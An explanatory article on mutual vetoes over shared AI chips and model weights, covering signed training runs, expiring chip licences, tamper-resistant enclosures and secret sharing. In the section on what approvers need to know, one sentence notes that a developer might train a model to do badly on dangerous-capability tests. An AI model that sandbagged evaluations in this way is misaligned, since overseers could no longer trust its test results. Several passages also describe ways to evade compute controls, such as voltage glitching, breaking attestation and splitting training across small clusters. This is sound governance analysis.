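# Mutual vetoes over shared AI compute and models as a deterrent to defection

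## What a mutual veto over AI is

A mutual veto over artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which two or more parties depend on the same AI resource and each can block its use by withholding cooperation. The parties might be states, blocs of states or companies that develop AI, and the resource might be a large stock of specialised AI chips or a trained AI model. Proponents hope that such arrangements would deter parties from breaking an agreement about AI, because a party that raced ahead alone would lose access to something it needs. No mutual veto is known to be in operation over frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

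The proposals stem from a worry that a state with better AI systems could use them for AI research, build still better ones, and extend its lead until rivals can no longer catch up. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that this prospect can push states to act rashly early on, either by taking risks to start such a feedback loop or by trying to stop others before it starts. An agreement to develop AI slowly could help both sides if each expects the other to keep it. Defection means breaking or leaving an agreement to gain an advantage over those who keep it. For example, a defector might secretly carry out a forbidden training run or deploy a powerful model without the agreed safety measures.

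### Chips, models and signatures

"Compute" means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing those chips do. In training, a model learns from vast amounts of data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the most compute-intensive part of development. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together. It produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and has it answer questions or carry out tasks. Many copies of the same model can run at once.

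A veto over chips is easier to imagine than a veto over model weights, because the owner of a chip can physically keep other people away from it. Weights are a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run, so a party that has already copied them loses little when the others withhold consent. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing AI through compute on this contrast. Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide and easy to count, and a few firms dominate key steps of their production, while data, algorithms and trained models spread easily.

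In most of these schemes, parties would give consent with a digital signature. The signer holds a secret key and gives everyone else a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a short code, which is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the code came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since. A party is an approver if a job, a licence or a rule change cannot take effect without its signature. The chips in a mutual veto would carry every approver's public key and start a job only after checking a valid signature from each one. A valid signature proves that an approver accepted a description of the job, but not that the description is honest.

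### Two blocs and one site

In a hypothetical example, two blocs, A and B, share a site with 1,000,000 AI chips. A keeps another 200,000 chips outside the site and B keeps 100,000. These are their outside compute, the chips that a party can use and that the veto does not cover.

Two blocs can have equal rights to stop the site and still be unequally exposed to a stop. Suppose they divide the site's capacity equally, so that A normally works with 700,000 chips and B with 600,000. If the site stops, A falls to 200,000 chips, losing about 71 per cent of its compute, and B falls to 100,000, losing about 83 per cent. A then has twice as many chips as B, whereas before the stop it had only a sixth more.

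### Joint permission and the mutual off-switch

Under joint permission, nothing runs until every required party has approved it. Under a mutual off-switch, work runs until any one party stops it. Either way, each bloc can stop the other's work, and the two designs may give much the same results as long as both blocs respond promptly. They differ when a bloc does nothing, which blocks work under joint permission but not under a mutual off-switch.

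Suppose A wants to train a new model on 400,000 of its 500,000 shared chips and sends B a description of the job on Monday. B does not answer, perhaps because its officials cannot agree or because the message never arrived. Under joint permission, the chips stay idle as long as B is silent, but under a mutual off-switch, the training starts on Monday and runs to the end without a reply from B.

Each design can therefore be abused in a different way. With an off-switch, A gains by withholding information from B or by cutting the line that carries B's stop signal. With joint permission, B can hold up all of A's work, including harmless jobs, without giving a reason. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that discussed shared control of AI systems some years before the present proposals, warns that parties might shut a system down so often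 that it would no longer be worth sharing. It also considers a shutdown command that needs every party's consent. This is the reverse of a mutual veto, because any one party could keep the system running against the wishes of all the others.

An expiring permission falls between the two designs. An operating licence is a signed permission with an end date, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops. Aarne and Petrie apply a similar rule to the software that governs the chips: each approved version might last three months, after which the device locks down unless the approvers have signed a new version or an extension. If every approver had to sign each renewal, B's silence would change nothing on Monday but would stop the site within three months. Cutting the line to B would no longer help A for long, because the chips would stop without a new signature even if no order to stop reached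 them. A shorter licence makes the arrangement behave more like joint permission.

### Arrangements that resemble a mutual veto

A kill switch that only one party controls is a one-sided veto. Sastry and colleagues describe such a veto when they discuss remote enforcement, in which a regulator periodically renews a digital licence on each chip, and a chip whose licence has expired stops or slows down. The chip's user has no similar power over the regulator. Commentators also use the phrase for national power over AI services. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, in Tech Policy Press, for example, refers to "an effective kill switch for US AI". In the two-bloc example, if only A could lock the site, A could shut B out and keep using everything, leaving B with 100,000 chips against A's 1,200,000. Such a switch may well deter B, but it does not restrain A.

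Inspection lets a party detect a breach but not stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, with a US-China executive council, that would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and at first give inspectors continuing physical access to them. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can report it, but the chips keep running until someone acts on the report. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, partly to reduce the number of inspections needed. Aarne and Petrie likewise distinguish agreements that rely on verification from agreements whose rules the chips enforce. They think verification alone would probably make the more stable agreement, because a party that found a secret way around enforced rules could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked.

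A mutual veto differs from voting in an international body in who can block a decision and how it is enforced. If two parties vote and both must agree, each has a veto. If there are five parties and any three votes carry a decision, two of them can lose every time. In general, where a decision needs k of n votes, a party can block it alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking position, since the others could otherwise pass a rule that throttles the type of chip or model one state mainly uses. A state can also ignore a resolution it disagrees with. Under a mutual veto, the shared chips do not start if one party withholds its signature, even if another disputes its right to do so, unless that other party has found a way to break the lock.

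Sabotage is the deterrent most similar to a mutual veto. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states already deter one another by threatening to disable each other's AI projects, by means ranging from covert tampering with a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A saboteur needs nobody's agreement and can attack any chips it can find, including the 200,000 that A keeps outside the shared site. A party that uses a veto exercises a right its rival granted beforehand, and can stop only the shared compute. The veto does no damage, and the party can lift it the next day.

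### Origin of the idea

The idea goes back at least to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which describes two institutes so worried about each other's use of a new AI technology that each grants the other some control over its own use in return for the same right. Its simplest example is a computer that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to AI chips and called it multiparty control. The chips would start a job only when all parties had signed it. They cited as a precedent permissive action links, the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon, though those people normally serve the same chain of command, whereas the signers here might be rivals. They also called the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. In March 2025,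 Hendrycks and colleagues mentioned "joint off-switches" as one way to make MAIM more stable, but gave no design. The explicit "mutual veto" came a month later in Aarne and Petrie's work on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed secure processor and tamper-resistant enclosure that check or enforce rules on an AI chip. In their simplest version, each bloc could disable much of the others' compute through operating licences. A narrower version, which would be harder to build, would cover only training runs that push the frontier or large new deployments of existing models. They did not expect anyone to use the veto regularly. It was meant to give states that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, and they described the result as a "less explosive" variant of MAIM.

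Governments are a long way from a mutual veto over AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that neither measure includes a means of enforcement or verification. The US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a later meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

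### The deterrence argument

Deterrence discourages people from an act through the consequences they expect. In deterrence by denial, they expect the attempt to fail, while in deterrence by punishment, they expect to lose more than they gain even if it succeeds.

A mutual veto could deter by denial or by punishment, depending on where the defector does its work. If A needs the shared site for a forbidden training run, B can block the run by withholding its signature, and B loses little because it can go on approving everything else. If A uses its 200,000 outside chips instead, B can't block the run and can only punish A by closing the shared site to A's other work. B must then expect A to do the same in return, and B would lose the use of its own half of the site.

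The argument that a mutual veto would deter defection, then, depends on four premises.

1. Each party needs the shared resource. If A's 200,000 outside chips are enough for the run it has in mind, and for the rest of its work too, then B's veto threatens very little.

2. The other party sees a breach in time. B has to find out while stopping the site can still affect the outcome. Once A has finished training a model and copied the weights to its own chips, a stop may hurt A but does not take the model away.

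3. The wronged party would use its veto. B would have to give up 500,000 chips' worth of its own work to punish A, and A may doubt that it would. Aarne and Petrie's model of such agreements takes a similar reaction for granted: once one side detects a breach, it abandons the agreement's restrictions as well.

4. The defector's loss outweighs its gain. A must value continued use of the site, and whatever else the agreement gives it, above the advantage that it expects from going ahead alone. If A believes that the advantage would be decisive and permanent, even the loss of all 1,000,000 shared chips might not be enough to stop it.

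## Vetoes over chips and training runs

A bloc has a veto over shared chips only if the chips stop without its signature. In the two main designs, the approvers either sign each large job before it starts (a signed workload) or keep renewing an operating licence that lets a chip run whatever its user chooses.

### Proposing and signing a training run

Suppose A plans a 90-day training run on 400,000 of its 500,000 shared chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful arithmetic operations per second, the run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

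A's engineers first describe the job. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a developer loading a job onto the chips might declare whether it is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model weights, training data and user data. For B to judge the run, A would probably have to add the list of chips, the dates and an upper limit on operations. A could also attach a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash commits A to one version without showing B the code.

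A signs the description and sends it to B, whose officials sign the same text or decline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this kind of multiparty control among features states could require in the latest AI chips.

Signatures alone would not stop A from getting approval for a small run and then starting a large one, so the hardware has to tie the approval to the job. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a way to do this through the network that connects the chips. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and in this scheme they encrypt everything they send. A small security processor beside each chip, the guarantee processor, handles the keys. The steps are roughly these:

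1. A declares which chips will send data to which others, giving each chip's identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor requests permission to send data to the chips on its list. The request can include limits on time and bandwidth.
3. The approvers' system returns a certificate and the public keys of the listed chips. At the shared site, the certificate would need the signatures of both blocs.
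4. Each guarantee processor generates a random key for its outgoing data, encrypts a copy of the key for every listed chip, and sends the copies out.
5. The listed chips recover the key and can read the data. To any other chip the data are unintelligible.

If B declines to sign, no certificate arrives at step 3 and the 400,000 chips can't work as one cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fastest links between Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 3 per cent of a chip's computing power, which seems tolerable for a site of this kind.

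### Renewing and refusing a licence

An operating licence that expires can stop a run already under way, even if A blocks every order to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore call expiry the only reliable remote off-switch in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

The most detailed design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), places thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Every block controls some simple but necessary function, such as routing data left or right, and keeps a count of how much more work it will allow. The count is zero when the chip powers on. The block then generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the approvers, who sign a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against public keys built into its circuitry and raises the count. Each operation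 lowers the count by one, and at zero the function stops. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the block will have generated a new random number since.

To unlock a chip by force, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Because the count measures operations rather than days, A could make a licence last longer by running its chips slowly, though a chip's count resets to zero if it loses power.

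Petrie leaves open who the approvers should be, but suggests that several independent parties might have to cooperate to use the signing keys, so that someone who stole one key could not unlock the chips. If A and B each held a necessary key, the licence would become a mutual veto. Each bloc would also depend on the other's competence, because if B lost its key and every backup, the chips would never run again.

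For a rough calculation, Petrie assumes that the shared site has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and that each block needs two signed licences a day. This comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not look at them individually, so computers belonging to A and B would sign automatically. B would exercise its veto by instructing its computers to stop signing for A's chips.

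Suppose each licence covers seven days of full-speed work, and on day 40 of the run B discovers that A has misdescribed it. B stops signing licences. The chips last received one on day 35, so they stop on day 42. With 30-day licences, A would have kept going until day 60, two-thirds of the way through the run. But if licences are very short, a broken connection could stop the whole site by accident. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise points out that chips can check licences entirely offline, so even an isolated data centre could receive renewals by physical delivery.

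A could still use the work done before a stop on day 42 if it had saved the partly trained weights and could take them off the site. Its 200,000 outside chips could then finish the remaining 48 days' work in about 96 days.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which performance falls to 1 per cent. A's 400,000 chips would then do the work of 4,000.

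### What each approver needs to know

How much B has to see depends on the rule it is checking. If the blocs have agreed only that no run may exceed 2 × 10²⁷ operations, B needs to know that A's run stayed below the limit and that A did no further training out of sight.

Petrie and colleagues propose using signed receipts to verify the limit itself. A guarantee processor records how many operations its chip contributed to an intermediate result and passes the record on with the result. Other processors add up the records from all 400,000 chips and produce a single claim that the run used fewer than 2 × 10²⁷ operations. B can check the signature on the claim without learning the exact size of the run or how A designed the model.

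B can check for hidden training by comparing the receipts with the capacity of the chips. In 90 days, A's 500,000 shared chips can carry out about 1.56 × 10²⁷ operations. If A's receipts show 1.24 × 10²⁷ for the approved run and 0.2 × 10²⁷ for other jobs, A still has to account for 0.12 × 10²⁷. If some chips had been idle, the guarantee processors could confirm it. This check works only for chips that have guarantee processors, so B can't use it to detect hidden chips elsewhere.

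B has to sign the description before the chips start work, and receipts arrive only once they are running. The blocs could therefore combine the two designs, with B signing the description at the start and then renewing the licences each week only if the latest receipts matched it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar link for existing chips, in which the owner would get a new licence only after auditors had received evidence of permitted use.

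B could also ask for part of the job to be repeated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a procedure in which a data centre that both sides trust reruns a declared job and reports only whether the declaration was true. However, A would have to hand over its code, and two blocs that distrust each other may struggle to agree on a data centre to trust with it.

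Rules about safety are harder to check without revealing secrets than rules about size. Petrie and colleagues describe tests that hide A's model from B and B's questions from A, and reveal only the score. Researchers have built a prototype on existing security hardware. But A might have trained its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and no one yet knows how to rule this out without inspecting the training. If a rule is too vague for a machine to apply, B might send a representative to read A's records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember.

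An approver that sees only totals would miss some evasions. A could train a large system as a set of smaller networks, each below the limit, and connect them later. Petrie and colleagues suggest looking for many similar runs happening at the same time and asking developers what each model is for. B would then learn more about A's research programme than it would from a claim about operations alone. A also can't use its chips to prove that it means well, because a search for flaws in a computer system looks much the same whether the goal is to repair them or exploit them.

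### Why both blocs must trust the hardware

B has to worry that A will bypass the lock, and A has to worry that B has hidden a way to spy on its work or shut down its chips outside the agreed procedure. The flexHEG is meant to resolve both worries. Its guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can observe and encrypt whatever enters or leaves. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the processor. Sensors in the enclosure's wall, such as a fine conductive mesh, detect break-in attempts. The enclosure can then erase the secret keys or destroy the chip with a voltage surge.

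Petrie and Aarne argue that a seal that only reveals tampering is enough for verification, but not for guarantees about what a chip will do in future. A veto is such a guarantee. If A broke open 400,000 chips, B would know from the broken seals, but A might still be able to use the chips. For a veto, the enclosure has to disable a chip before the attacker gains control of it, while letting out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build than one around each chip, but an attacker who opened it would reach many chips at once.

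A bloc is unlikely to trust such a device if its rival designed it in private. Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design process in which engineers from each side justify every choice to the other. They cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards in ways that outsiders could easily miss. The blocs might adapt existing open-source designs for the processor and its software. Physical defences are harder to check in the finished product, so the blocs may need to design those together from scratch.

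If the blocs can't work together that closely, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every instruction would pass through both, and the chip would lock unless their outputs matched. A secret flaw in A's processor could not unlock the chip, because B's processor would give a different answer. But the arrangement also creates a veto outside the agreement, because B could build its processor to give wrong answers on a hidden command, then stop A's chips at will and blame a malfunction. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that extra processors may make such sabotage more likely. They mention a vote among three processors to settle disagreements, but with only two blocs it is unclear who would make the third.

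The mechanism that compares the two outputs also needs protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest nested enclosures, each from a different bloc, so that each bloc would have to defeat the other's enclosure to reach the mechanism. They say this duplication might, for example, raise overhead from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them secure. They advise against doing the same with guarantee processors, because the bloc that built them could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other's chips.

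### Supervising and testing production

A factory could depart from even a perfect design, so Aarne and Petrie would place representatives of each bloc in the factories, lock the manufacturing equipment to the approved design, and send finished processors to randomly chosen testing centres. Buyers would receive a random mix of devices, so a bloc that had tampered with one batch could not arrange to buy it.

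Testers would then examine a random sample of the finished devices in detail, for example 1 in 1,000. If a saboteur has slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, each has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the testers have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. In general, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the sampling rate and n is the number of compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but a footnote mistakenly describes the formula as the chance that the sample contains no compromised chips.

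Inspectors may sample a compromised chip and still miss its flaw. If a detailed examination finds the flaw only half the time, the effective sampling rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

| Compromised chips | Chance of catching at least one if tests always find the flaw | Chance if tests find it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

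Sampling therefore defends well against a secret training run, which would need tens or hundreds of thousands of compromised chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, which may need only one. A factory test also can't show what happens to a chip afterwards. Aarne and Petrie would add random on-site inspections, cameras, and logs of when each chip was off, since someone may have switched it off to tamper with it.

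### All compute or only frontier runs

The simplest operating licence lets B veto the use of particular chips in A's possession, but not particular jobs. If B cut off only the 400,000 chips in the disputed run, A could move the run to its other 100,000 and continue at a quarter of the speed. To be sure of stopping the run, B would have to cut off all 500,000 chips, including any that serve A's banks and hospitals, unless the blocs had agreed baseline rules for such work.

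For routine disputes, a veto limited to frontier training runs is clearly better because it would do much less damage. A would lose the new model but could use all 500,000 chips for something else. B could object to one run without shutting down half the site, so A would have less reason to retaliate by shutting down the other half.

A veto over frontier training runs is harder to build because the chips have to distinguish those runs from everything else. The obvious method is to count operations and set a limit, but Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists several ways around such limits. A developer could improve an existing model with further training that stays below the limit, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or spend more compute on running the model instead of training it. Better algorithms would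 also make a fixed limit less meaningful every year.

Software can help recognise training that a user has labelled as something else. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers obtained these results in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a site that ran 2,000 jobs a day could expect about 100 of them to be misclassified.

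A compromise would be to require signatures only for clusters above a certain size, say 10,000 chips. The chips would only have to check how many others they were connected to, which the encrypted network already controls. A might avoid the requirement by training one model across 40 smaller clusters that exchange little data. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, but the method is improving quickly, and a limit on cluster size would become less useful if the method worked for larger models.

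### Readiness in 2026

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. The ratings run from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative", which means a concept has no clear path to implementation. These entries are the most relevant to a mutual veto:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype |
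| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D | Years of design and manufacture |
| FlexHEG records of training | Requires R&D | Strong physical security |
| Remote attestation and licensing | Near-term on commercial security hardware; requires R&D against states | Resistance to a state that holds the chips |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | No continuous monitoring |

The signed workload has the lowest rating, although its cryptography is the easy part. Ansari's open questions are largely about organisation: who manages the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one of them doesn't answer, and how much delay the approvals add. Two governments could settle most of these by negotiation, but they would also need a chip that withstands a state's engineers, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly against a secret private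 project with a budget of about $1 billion. He treats a state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious case, but it is the normal case in a mutual veto. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per chip.

Some of the components exist. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has identity keys built in at manufacture, checks its firmware for a valid signature, and supports remote attestation. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. Such measurements help show what a chip is doing, but a veto also needs a way to stop the chip.

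In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training, four include kill switches, and three include licences in the chip's firmware. These counts don't measure how well the mechanisms work.

New hardware would take years to replace existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add built-in flexHEGs to all leading chip designs, and older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in October 2026, flexHEG chips would displace the others between mid-2030 and late 2034. The designers' goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be faster, but an attacker with physical access can sometimes get past the signature check by disturbing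 the chip's voltage at the right moment.

A and B could have a cruder veto much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the control of declared sites technically solvable, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point if all other controls fail. At the shared site, the blocs could place two switches in series on the power supply, one staffed by each bloc. Either bloc could then shut down the site without any new chip technology. But the site has to be on somebody's territory, and the host could expel the other bloc's staff and reconnect the power. Locks inside the chips would still work after a seizure, as long as the host could not break them.

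## Vetoes over model weights and access

Suppose A and B have trained a model together at the shared site, and neither wants the other to use it alone. Stealing 1 per cent of the site's chips would give A only 1 per cent of its compute, but copying the weights once would give A the whole model, and B might not notice because nothing would be missing. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes. B could then no longer veto A's use of the model elsewhere, although it could still stop A from running it on the shared chips. A lock on the model therefore has to work every time, because one compromised device may be enough for such a theft.

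Commercial developers face a similar choice between control and distribution. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes two usual ways to offer a model. A developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone run the model, but it then loses control over how the model is used. The developer keeps control if it holds on to the weights and runs the model for users over the internet, but users then have to accept whatever filters and changes it imposes.

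### Splitting a secret between two blocs

Secret sharing divides a number into pieces, called shares, that are useless until someone combines them. For example, to share the secret number 42 between blocs A and B, a computer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 77, and gives it to A. It gives 65 to B, because 77 + 65 = 142, and the last two digits of 142 are 42. The blocs can recover the secret by adding their shares and keeping the last two digits.

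Neither bloc learns anything about the secret from its own share. The computer picked A's 77 without regard to the secret. B's 65 fits all hundred possible secrets equally well, because the secret would be 42 if A held 77, 43 if A held 78, and so on. Real systems use the same rule with larger numbers. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, write the rule as x = x₀ + x₁ mod 2ⁿ, where x₀ and x₁ are the two shares and "mod 2ⁿ" means keeping only the last n binary digits.

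The blocs could split every weight in this way, but encrypting the weights and splitting the key is simpler. Either bloc can then store the encrypted file, and a thief who copies it cannot read it without both shares. If B destroys its share and all backups, nobody can read that file again.

This protects a model in storage but not in use, because ordinary chips need the unencrypted weights to run it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that without special protection, whoever controls the machine can read the weights in its memory and on the connections between chips. If A and B combined their shares at a data centre that A runs, A could save the decrypted weights and would never need B's share again. In some schemes each bloc applies its share separately, so the whole key never exists in one place, but decryption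 still produces the same readable weights.

The same problem arises earlier, during training. If A trains the model on ordinary chips, A has a complete copy before anyone splits a key, and B has to trust A to delete that copy.

### Releasing the key only to attested hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware encrypts the memory, detects tampering and provides remote attestation, a signed report of the software it has loaded. Before releasing their shares, A and B would each check that the report matched the software they had agreed on. Each would then encrypt its share so that only the attested hardware could read it. The hardware would combine the shares and decrypt the weights inside the protected area. B would keep its veto as long as the agreed software stopped running when B withheld a renewal and never let the weights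 out.

The loss of speed is small. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four chips and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent because the chips had to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchanged. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent when running models on the older H100. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, so their training figure may not hold for a frontier run that connects thousands of machines.

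They also assumed that the hardware was secure. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a form of attestation for large models, similarly assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware is trustworthy and leaves out physical attacks. In a mutual veto, however, one of the blocs may control the building that houses the chips. SecurityWeek reported that university researchers with physical access to the machine had defeated current attestation, including Nvidia's. Both blocs would also have to trust the manufacturer, because the signed report's authenticity ultimately depends on the manufacturer's keys. FlexHEG hardware is meant to remove both weaknesses, but no version yet exists that can withstand attacks by a state.

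### Computing on shares

The blocs could avoid relying on such hardware by never putting the model back together. In secure multi-party computation, each bloc would hold one share of every weight on its own machines, and the machines would exchange messages to compute the model's answers.

Addition is easy because the blocs don't have to exchange any messages. Suppose they also split the number 7 into shares, 90 for A and 17 for B. A adds its two shares, 77 and 90, and keeps the last two digits, 67. B adds 65 and 17 to get 82. These are shares of the right answer, 49, because 67 + 82 = 149 and the last two digits are 49.

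Multiplication is harder because each bloc's share of one number has to be multiplied by the other bloc's share of the other. *CryptPEFT* (2025) describes the usual solution, which relies on three numbers prepared in advance: two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The blocs hold shares of all three but don't know the numbers themselves. To multiply x by y, they reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. The product is then

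xy = c + db + ea + de,

and each bloc can calculate its share of the right-hand side alone. If x is 42, y is 7, a is 13 and b is 21, the blocs reveal only 29 and 86. They end up with shares of 94, the last two digits of 294. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers, since reusing them would give away how the secrets are related.

This is the most secure of the remedies, and it doesn't depend on a chip that can resist tampering by A's engineers. Without B's files, A's files are random numbers, and B can stop the model mid-sentence by switching off its own machines.

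The price is speed. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an ordinary system takes tens of milliseconds to produce one with a 70-billion-parameter model. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that hide the user's input, the weights or both. From published results on smaller models, they projected these costs for methods that use shares:

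| Method | Time per token, 70 billion parameters | Time per token, 405 billion parameters | Data exchanged per token, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with random numbers from a dealer | About 2 minutes | About 6 minutes | 58 GB |
| Three parties | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours | 21 GB |
| Two parties, partly using encrypted arithmetic | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours | 18 GB |

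At 70 billion parameters, a 500-token answer would take about 16 hours with the fastest method and 48 days with the slowest. The 16 hours excludes delivering about 1.4 terabytes of prepared keys, which would take about 20 more minutes over a fast local network. These are projections from systems tested under different conditions, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. But all the methods are so much slower than ordinary use that these details hardly matter.

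Tests have involved much smaller models. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run with full cryptographic protection of this kind had 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024. In *Comet* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters each took more than an hour to produce 16 tokens, and communication took up over 90 per cent of that time. Faster connections would help, but *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that small models ran 50 to 200 times slower even when no data had to cross a network. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model computed on shares, compared with a slowdown of less than 7 per cent on protected hardware.

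The methods are getting faster, but slowly compared with the gap. Ma and colleagues made one leading method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster on small models. Even at 1.5 times, engineers would need about 17 such improvements in a row to close a thousandfold gap.

A mutual veto would probably add more overhead than these figures suggest. Many of the systems hide only the user's question, and Ma and colleagues assume by default that the weights are public. Most are also designed for parties that follow the procedure honestly while trying to learn what they can. Rival blocs might send false messages, and protecting against that adds more overhead. The blocs would also need a trustworthy source of random numbers, because if a dealer leaked them to A, A could work out the weights. Computing on shares might suit a rare decision for which both blocs could wait a day, but not a model that millions of people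 use.

### Running a service together

A jointly run service would keep the weights in one facility, staffed by both blocs, and send users only the model's answers. The model could run at almost full speed. Both blocs would have to approve any change to the model or its filters, and either bloc could stop the service.

This arrangement depends on who controls the building. If bloc A hosted the facility and expelled bloc B's staff, the decrypted weights might still be in the machines' memory. To reduce this risk, the blocs could encrypt the stored weights with a split key and give B's staff a switch that cuts the power. Cutting the power would clear the memory and leave A with an encrypted file and half the key, but B's staff would have to reach the switch before A copied the weights. Users' questions might also contain military or commercial secrets, so the blocs would probably want protected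 hardware inside the facility.

Even if the service is secure, A could collect millions of its answers and use them to train an imitation. Cheng and colleagues require their own proposal to resist such copying. Under that proposal, people run a model on their own machines but need the owner's permission for each question. The user sends the owner a fingerprint of the question and gets back a code made with the owner's secret key. Without a valid code, the model gives useless answers.

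If A and B both had to contribute to each code, B would keep its veto even after A had copied the file. But A would then have the complete file to study, so this works only if A can't remove the check. Cheng and colleagues say a secure scheme must meet this condition and call for more research on how to do so.

### Revocable and irrevocable access

A mutual veto requires that each party be able to revoke the other's access, because B cannot stop A from using a model that A is free to keep. But a party that has fallen behind may worry more about being cut off. If B's hospitals and ministries relied on the joint model, A could extract concessions by threatening to withhold its next signature.

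Irrevocable access protects B from that threat. Petrie and colleagues describe providing it through "controlled deployment", in which a developer allows a model to run only on particular flexHEG chips. If A encrypted a model for chips in B's possession, B could query the model in private for as long as the chips worked. B could not extract the weights, remove the safeguards or pass the model on, and A could not revoke B's access. Aarne and Petrie list this kind of sharing and the mutual veto as separate ways to preserve a balance of power.

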